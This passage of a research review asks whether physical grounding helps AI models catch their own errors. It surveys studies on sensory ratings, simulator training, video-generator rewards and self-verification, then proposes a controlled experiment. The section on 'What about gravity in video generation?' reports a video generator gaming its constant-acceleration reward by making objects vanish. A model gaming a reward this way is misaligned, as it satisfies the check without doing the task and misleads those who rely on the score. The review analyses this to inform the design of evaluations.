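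Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's estimate of whether it could answer a trivia question rose when the prompt included a source containing the answer, although they had trained it only on questions without sources. Its estimate also rose when they added useful hints to maths problems. So even in 2022, a model's confidence partly reflected whether it had the information it needed. If a model hasn't learned a fact such as someone's birthday, it needs an outside source to check its answer, and the check is only as reliable as that source.

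## Whether physical grounding is what makes the difference

Unlike a chatbot, a robot that learns to stack boxes has a camera, moves things, gets feedback when a prediction fails, and can look again before it acts. If the robot detected more of its own errors than the chatbot did, any of these differences could be the reason.

At least four things could make the difference, and the ramp clip helps to separate them. Sensory data would be recordings of real blocks sliding down real ramps. Interaction would be releasing blocks and seeing what happens. Labelled errors would be clips that someone has marked as faulty. Karbasi and colleagues proved that such labels can make detection possible where correct examples alone do not. An external check would be a program that times both blocks in the finished clip. The first three change the model during training, whereas an external check tests each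 output without changing the model.

Labels and checks can come from physical measurements, but also from people, a simulator or a proof checker. To show that grounding itself matters, a study would have to change a model's sensory data or its interaction with the physical world while keeping the labels and checks the same.

### Learning from images

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Six scales cover the senses, such as how much people experience "flower" by smelling, and five cover actions with parts of the body. The other seven, such as how exciting a word is, do not concern a particular sense or movement. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

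The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the comparisons in which they did not find that the model agreed less.

| Type of scale | Comparisons (four models) | No shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the senses and movement. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 was also greatest on scales that people's ratings link closely to vision. The strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

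This is suggestive, but images were not the only difference between the models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of visual training is hard to isolate because the companies disclose little about how they trained these models. Their results for taste suggest that something else changed too. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Photographs may show a model which things are food, but it could also learn that from text.

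A model can also get much closer to human ratings without any new sensory data. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how they experience words. This raised the correlation between word similarities in the model's ratings and those in people's ratings from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had not just memorised the answers.

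GPT-4o-mini accepts images, yet before this training its ratings on the visual scale had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Exposure to images evidently does not guarantee good answers about vision, at least when the questions ask for ratings. The training also had limits, since the model did no better than the original on five of the 11 scales when Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers instead of ratings.

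Of the four causes, Wu and colleagues varied labels, which came from people who have bodies. Neither study tested error detection. A model could underestimate how much people use their hands to experience a ball and still detect that a ball has passed through a wall.

### People with missing senses and wrong intuitions

Xu and colleagues cite research finding that people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. Someone who has never seen a banana could therefore reject the claim that ripe bananas are usually blue. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, similarly describe language as a source of new concepts in its own right, alongside seeing, tasting and grasping.

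This counts against the idea that a person must sense a property to catch errors about it. It does not show that language alone is enough, because blind people still touch, hear and move. Xu and colleagues point out that information from other senses can partly substitute for sight, but a text-only model has no other senses.

Physical experience also doesn't guarantee sound judgement. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a path that kept curving, although the ball travels straight once nothing is pushing it sideways. Many people also believe that if someone drops a ball while walking, it falls straight down, when it actually keeps moving forward as it falls.

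These students had spent their lives throwing and dropping things. A person with the second belief could mark a correct clip as faulty and pass a faulty one, although motion that seems right when drawn on paper may look odd in a video. The untrained viewers in *Physion-Eval* did judge videos, and they missed almost half of the clips with clear glitches. They still did better than every model. This could be because physical experience helps a good deal, or because people are better at spotting brief events or recognise the look of generated footage.

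### Training against a simulator

Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, used a simulator to train language models on mechanics. A program assembled random scenes from parts such as blocks, ramps and pulleys, ran them in the simulator, and turned the recorded motion into questions, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. The language model answered in text and received a reward if its number was within 5% of the simulator's.

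The researchers then tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% |

Three of the five gains fall just short of the "5-10 percentage points" in the paper's summary, and a gain of 4.4 points on 77 problems is only three or four problems. But all five models improved, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 17.9 points on a separate set of questions from an Indian entrance exam.

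Some of the improvement may not come from physics. Training the smallest model on ordinary maths problems, without a simulator, raised its olympiad score to 10.0%. This increase was more than half the gain from simulator training.

The training also involved little interaction with the simulator. The language model read a question, gave a number and learned whether it was right. It never released a block or chose what to try next, so the simulator served as an answer key. Of the four causes, this is closest to labelled errors, because the model received feedback on each of its own attempts. That feedback seems to have mattered, since the 32-billion-parameter model's olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9% when the researchers instead trained it to imitate solutions by stronger models. They suspect that imitation training changed the model too much and erased general skills.

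Grading by an answer key can also reward bad reasoning. For example, a model might treat a block and the movable wedge it slides on as a single object and still get the right number. To filter out such questions, Prabhudesai and colleagues removed parts of each scene or glued them together, then discarded any question whose answer did not change, which was about 15% of them. Without this filter, the smallest model's olympiad score rose to only 7.1%, instead of 13.2%.

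The study measured how well the models solve problems, not whether they notice when a solution is wrong. It gives a few examples of a trained model checking its intermediate steps, but too few to show how often those checks catch a mistake.

### Rewarding a video generator for obeying Newton

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained a video generator with rewards that a program calculates from its clips. They used simulated scenes of objects that fall, fly through the air, or slide up or down a ramp. In all of these, acceleration is constant, so velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next:

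v_{t+1} − 2v_t + v_{t−1} = 0

Software estimated the velocities from pixel movement, and the generator earned more reward the closer this expression came to zero. A second reward compared the generated clip's appearance with that of a simulated one. The researchers call this a mass reward, although it measures visual features rather than mass.

| Training | Error in position | Error in acceleration |
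|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on simulated clips | 0.110 | 3.32 |
| With both rewards | 0.096 | 3.04 |
| With the constant-acceleration reward only | 0.106 | 2.53 |

The last row has the lowest error in acceleration, but in some of its clips the object vanishes. A vanished object has no velocity, so it satisfies the equation perfectly. The generator therefore scored well without producing the right motion, and the appearance reward was needed to prevent this.

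The constant-acceleration reward would also miss the error in the ramp clip. Suppose one block accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the other at 3. After one, two and three seconds, the first block is moving at 2, 4 and 6 metres per second and the second at 3, 6 and 9. Both sequences satisfy the equation, which doesn't compare the blocks. The appearance reward might penalise the clip, but only because a simulator has already produced the correct version.

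Training with both rewards also helped in conditions outside the training range, such as steeper ramps and faster throws. The error in acceleration there fell from 6.15 to 5.16, which is still well above the error on familiar scenes before training with the rewards.

Le and colleagues improved generation but did not test error detection, and their method gave the generator no way to judge a clip. Their equation could serve as an external check on finished clips, but it would not flag any clip in which the object had vanished.

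Training a model for the physical world does not guarantee that it gets physics right, either. In *Principia*, the two lowest-scoring models were versions of Cosmos, which Nvidia built for robots and other physical uses.

### What watching cannot reveal

None of these training studies let a model act, so they don't show whether acting would help. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physically Viable World Models* that it should, because two physical systems can look identical until someone acts on them.

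For example, the acceleration of the sliding blocks does not depend on their mass, so no amount of footage of a block sliding down its ramp reveals how heavy it is. Pushing the block with a known force F on a level, frictionless surface does reveal its mass m, because its acceleration is F/m. A model that has only watched the blocks slide may therefore be unable to predict what a push will do.

The argument is sound, but it applies more to prediction than to error detection. To notice that the two blocks should have arrived together, a model does not need to know their masses, which the footage does not show.

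In other scenes, hidden properties make it unclear whether there is an error at all. If a ball hits a tower of blocks and the tower stays up, the ball could be light or the blocks could be heavy. A clip of the event is wrong only if no plausible combination of masses could produce it. Without more information, a detector should pass the clip, even if it has a lifetime of experience pushing things. Interaction would help if the detector could act on that particular ball, but nobody can push an object in a generated clip.

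Thorpe and colleagues limit their claim by accepting that strong prior knowledge, or data from a wide enough range of actions, may be enough to identify how a system works. Recorded video also contains many actions, such as people pushing, dropping and pouring things.

Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They showed GPT-5.5 still images of a ball at the top of a ramp, with a target such as a cup of water below, and asked what would happen. The model usually named the relevant effects but often said that the cup might tip and spill, when it did so in the simulation. They count this as a failure to predict the outcome. But the image and prompt did not give the friction or the weight of the cup, so "might" was a reasonable answer, and Thorpe and colleagues recommend conditional answers in such cases.

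Another test used a version of V-JEPA 2 trained partly on robot data, which records actions and their results. The model planned how a robot arm should push a wall, but it did not reliably adapt its plan when the wall was changed to concrete. Some experience of action was therefore not enough, although V-JEPA 2 differs from GPT-5.5 in too many ways for a comparison to show how much that experience helps.

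They themselves propose measuring hidden properties. In one simulation, a robot makes a test pour of an unknown liquid, and a program searches for the viscosity that best explains how fast the glass fills. The robot then uses that value to plan the real pour. Here, interaction helps because it produces a measurement at the time of use, so it is hard to distinguish the benefit of interaction from that of an external check.

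### The same generator with a different checker

External checks are much easier to study separately, because researchers can keep the same model and change only what judges its answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They tested it on the 24 puzzle and graph colouring (100 problems each), and on planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, with and without misleading names for the actions.

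In one arrangement, GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another, an ordinary program judged GPT-4's answers. In planning problems, for example, the program followed the plan step by step to check whether it reached the goal.

GPT-4's performance fell on almost all the tasks when it judged its own answers, and it fell further with more rounds. When a program judged the answers instead, performance rose substantially on all the tasks. Neither GPT-4 nor the programs had any contact with real blocks, so physical grounding can't explain the difference.

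Stechly and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to false alarms, in which GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers, but these can't be the whole explanation. Rejecting a correct answer doesn't lower the final score if the next attempt is just as likely to be right and there are enough rounds left. For the score to fall, later attempts must have been worse than the first, GPT-4 must have accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones, or the rounds must have run out.

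The content of the criticism hardly mattered. GPT-4 did about as well when the program only marked an answer wrong as when it explained the error. Most of the gain remained even when the researchers gave no criticism and just repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. The program therefore helped mostly by choosing among GPT-4's guesses, not by helping it learn from its errors.

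An external checker can't select a correct answer that the generator never produces. In the earlier tests by Kambhampati and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block-stacking problems, or 35%. If every problem were equally hard and every attempt independent, 15 attempts with a perfect checker would solve 99.8% of them. Real problems vary in difficulty, so that figure is too high. When the problems used misleading names, GPT-4 solved one of 600, and under the same assumptions 15 attempts would solve about 2.5%.

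Stav and colleagues' results on satisfiability problems suggest that models newer than GPT-4 are much better at checking their own answers to tasks like these, and they improved without physical grounding.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

OpenAI's release of research mathematics on 6 October 2026 is a much harder case because the problems had no answer key. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, an unreleased model worked on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Many come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

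International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that the remaining proofs, which lack such a check, may contain errors. The company consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that this was not an endorsement of the proofs.

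The warning soon proved justified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It also reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. One day is very little time to review hundreds of research papers, so the three withdrawals out of 722 can't be treated as an error rate.

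For a smaller release in August, OpenAI had supplied Lean proofs for all ten results. Quartz (2026) reports that none contained "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. People still have to check a complete Lean proof's statement against the claim in the paper, because the computer confirms only the statement as written in Lean, and the two may not match.

These results show that a model can do advanced work in a field where the best check is a program with no physical grounding, but they do not measure how well the model finds its own errors. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the reports omit how many faulty proofs the model itself had caught and discarded. As the company adds more Lean proofs, it could measure the model's error detection by recording its confidence in each manuscript before the formal check and comparing that with the result.

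Mathematics also can't settle whether physical grounding makes the difference, since even people who think grounding is essential for detecting physical errors expect a proof checker to catch errors in proofs.

### The missing experiment

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* sets out a test for research on concepts. If a grounded model and an ungrounded one do not differ measurably, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question being studied. The same test would work for error detection, but the studies so far have varied factors other than grounding or measured abilities other than error detection.

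| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Images in training, along with much else | Agreement with human ratings |
| Wu and colleagues | Human ratings in training | Agreement with human ratings |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Right-or-wrong feedback from a simulator | Answers to physics problems |
| Le and colleagues | Rewards calculated from the motion in clips | Quality of generated motion |
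| Thorpe and colleagues | The kind of model, with nothing matched | Predictions, videos and planned actions |
| Wang and colleagues | Labelled faulty clips in training | Detection of other models' errors |
| Stechly and colleagues | An outside program in place of self-checking | Correct answers and the checker's mistakes |

Only two studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Stechly and colleagues, measured error detection, and neither changed the model's grounding. A proper test would need models with the same design, size and amount of training that differ only in their experience of acting.

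One model, the actor, would choose how to push, drop and pour things, either with a robot or in a good simulator, and receive footage of the results. A second, the observer, would receive the same footage in the same order, with a record of each action, but would not choose any of the actions. A third would receive the footage without the record. If the actor did better than the observer, the benefit would come from choosing actions. If the two did equally well and both did better than the third model, a record of which actions led to which results would be enough.

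Labelled errors are hard to keep out of the comparison, because each time the actor predicts an outcome and sees a different one, it gets a labelled example of its own error. A further version of the observer should therefore receive the actor's failed predictions along with the footage. If that version matched the actor, the actor's advantage would come from the labels, which a developer could supply without a robot.

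After training, each model would generate clips from the same prompts and judge them without outside help. The researchers would use measurements and trained annotators to identify the faulty clips. A model that generates better physics will make fewer and probably subtler errors, so a low score on its own clips could mean only that its errors are harder to find. For this reason, the models should also judge one another's clips and a common set, and the researchers would have to report recall and false alarms for each set. To tell a recall of 60% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence, they would need about 350 faulty clips per model, which is well within the size of existing benchmarks.

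The test clips should include two kinds of errors. Some, such as a ball that flies off too fast after a push of known force, would depend on properties that footage doesn't show. Others, such as the arrival times in the ramp clip, could be detected from what a camera can record. If Thorpe and colleagues' argument applies to error detection, the actor should do better mainly on the first kind. An equal advantage on both kinds would suggest that acting teaches a model something more general about physics, which is closer to what LeCun and other critics of passive training expect.
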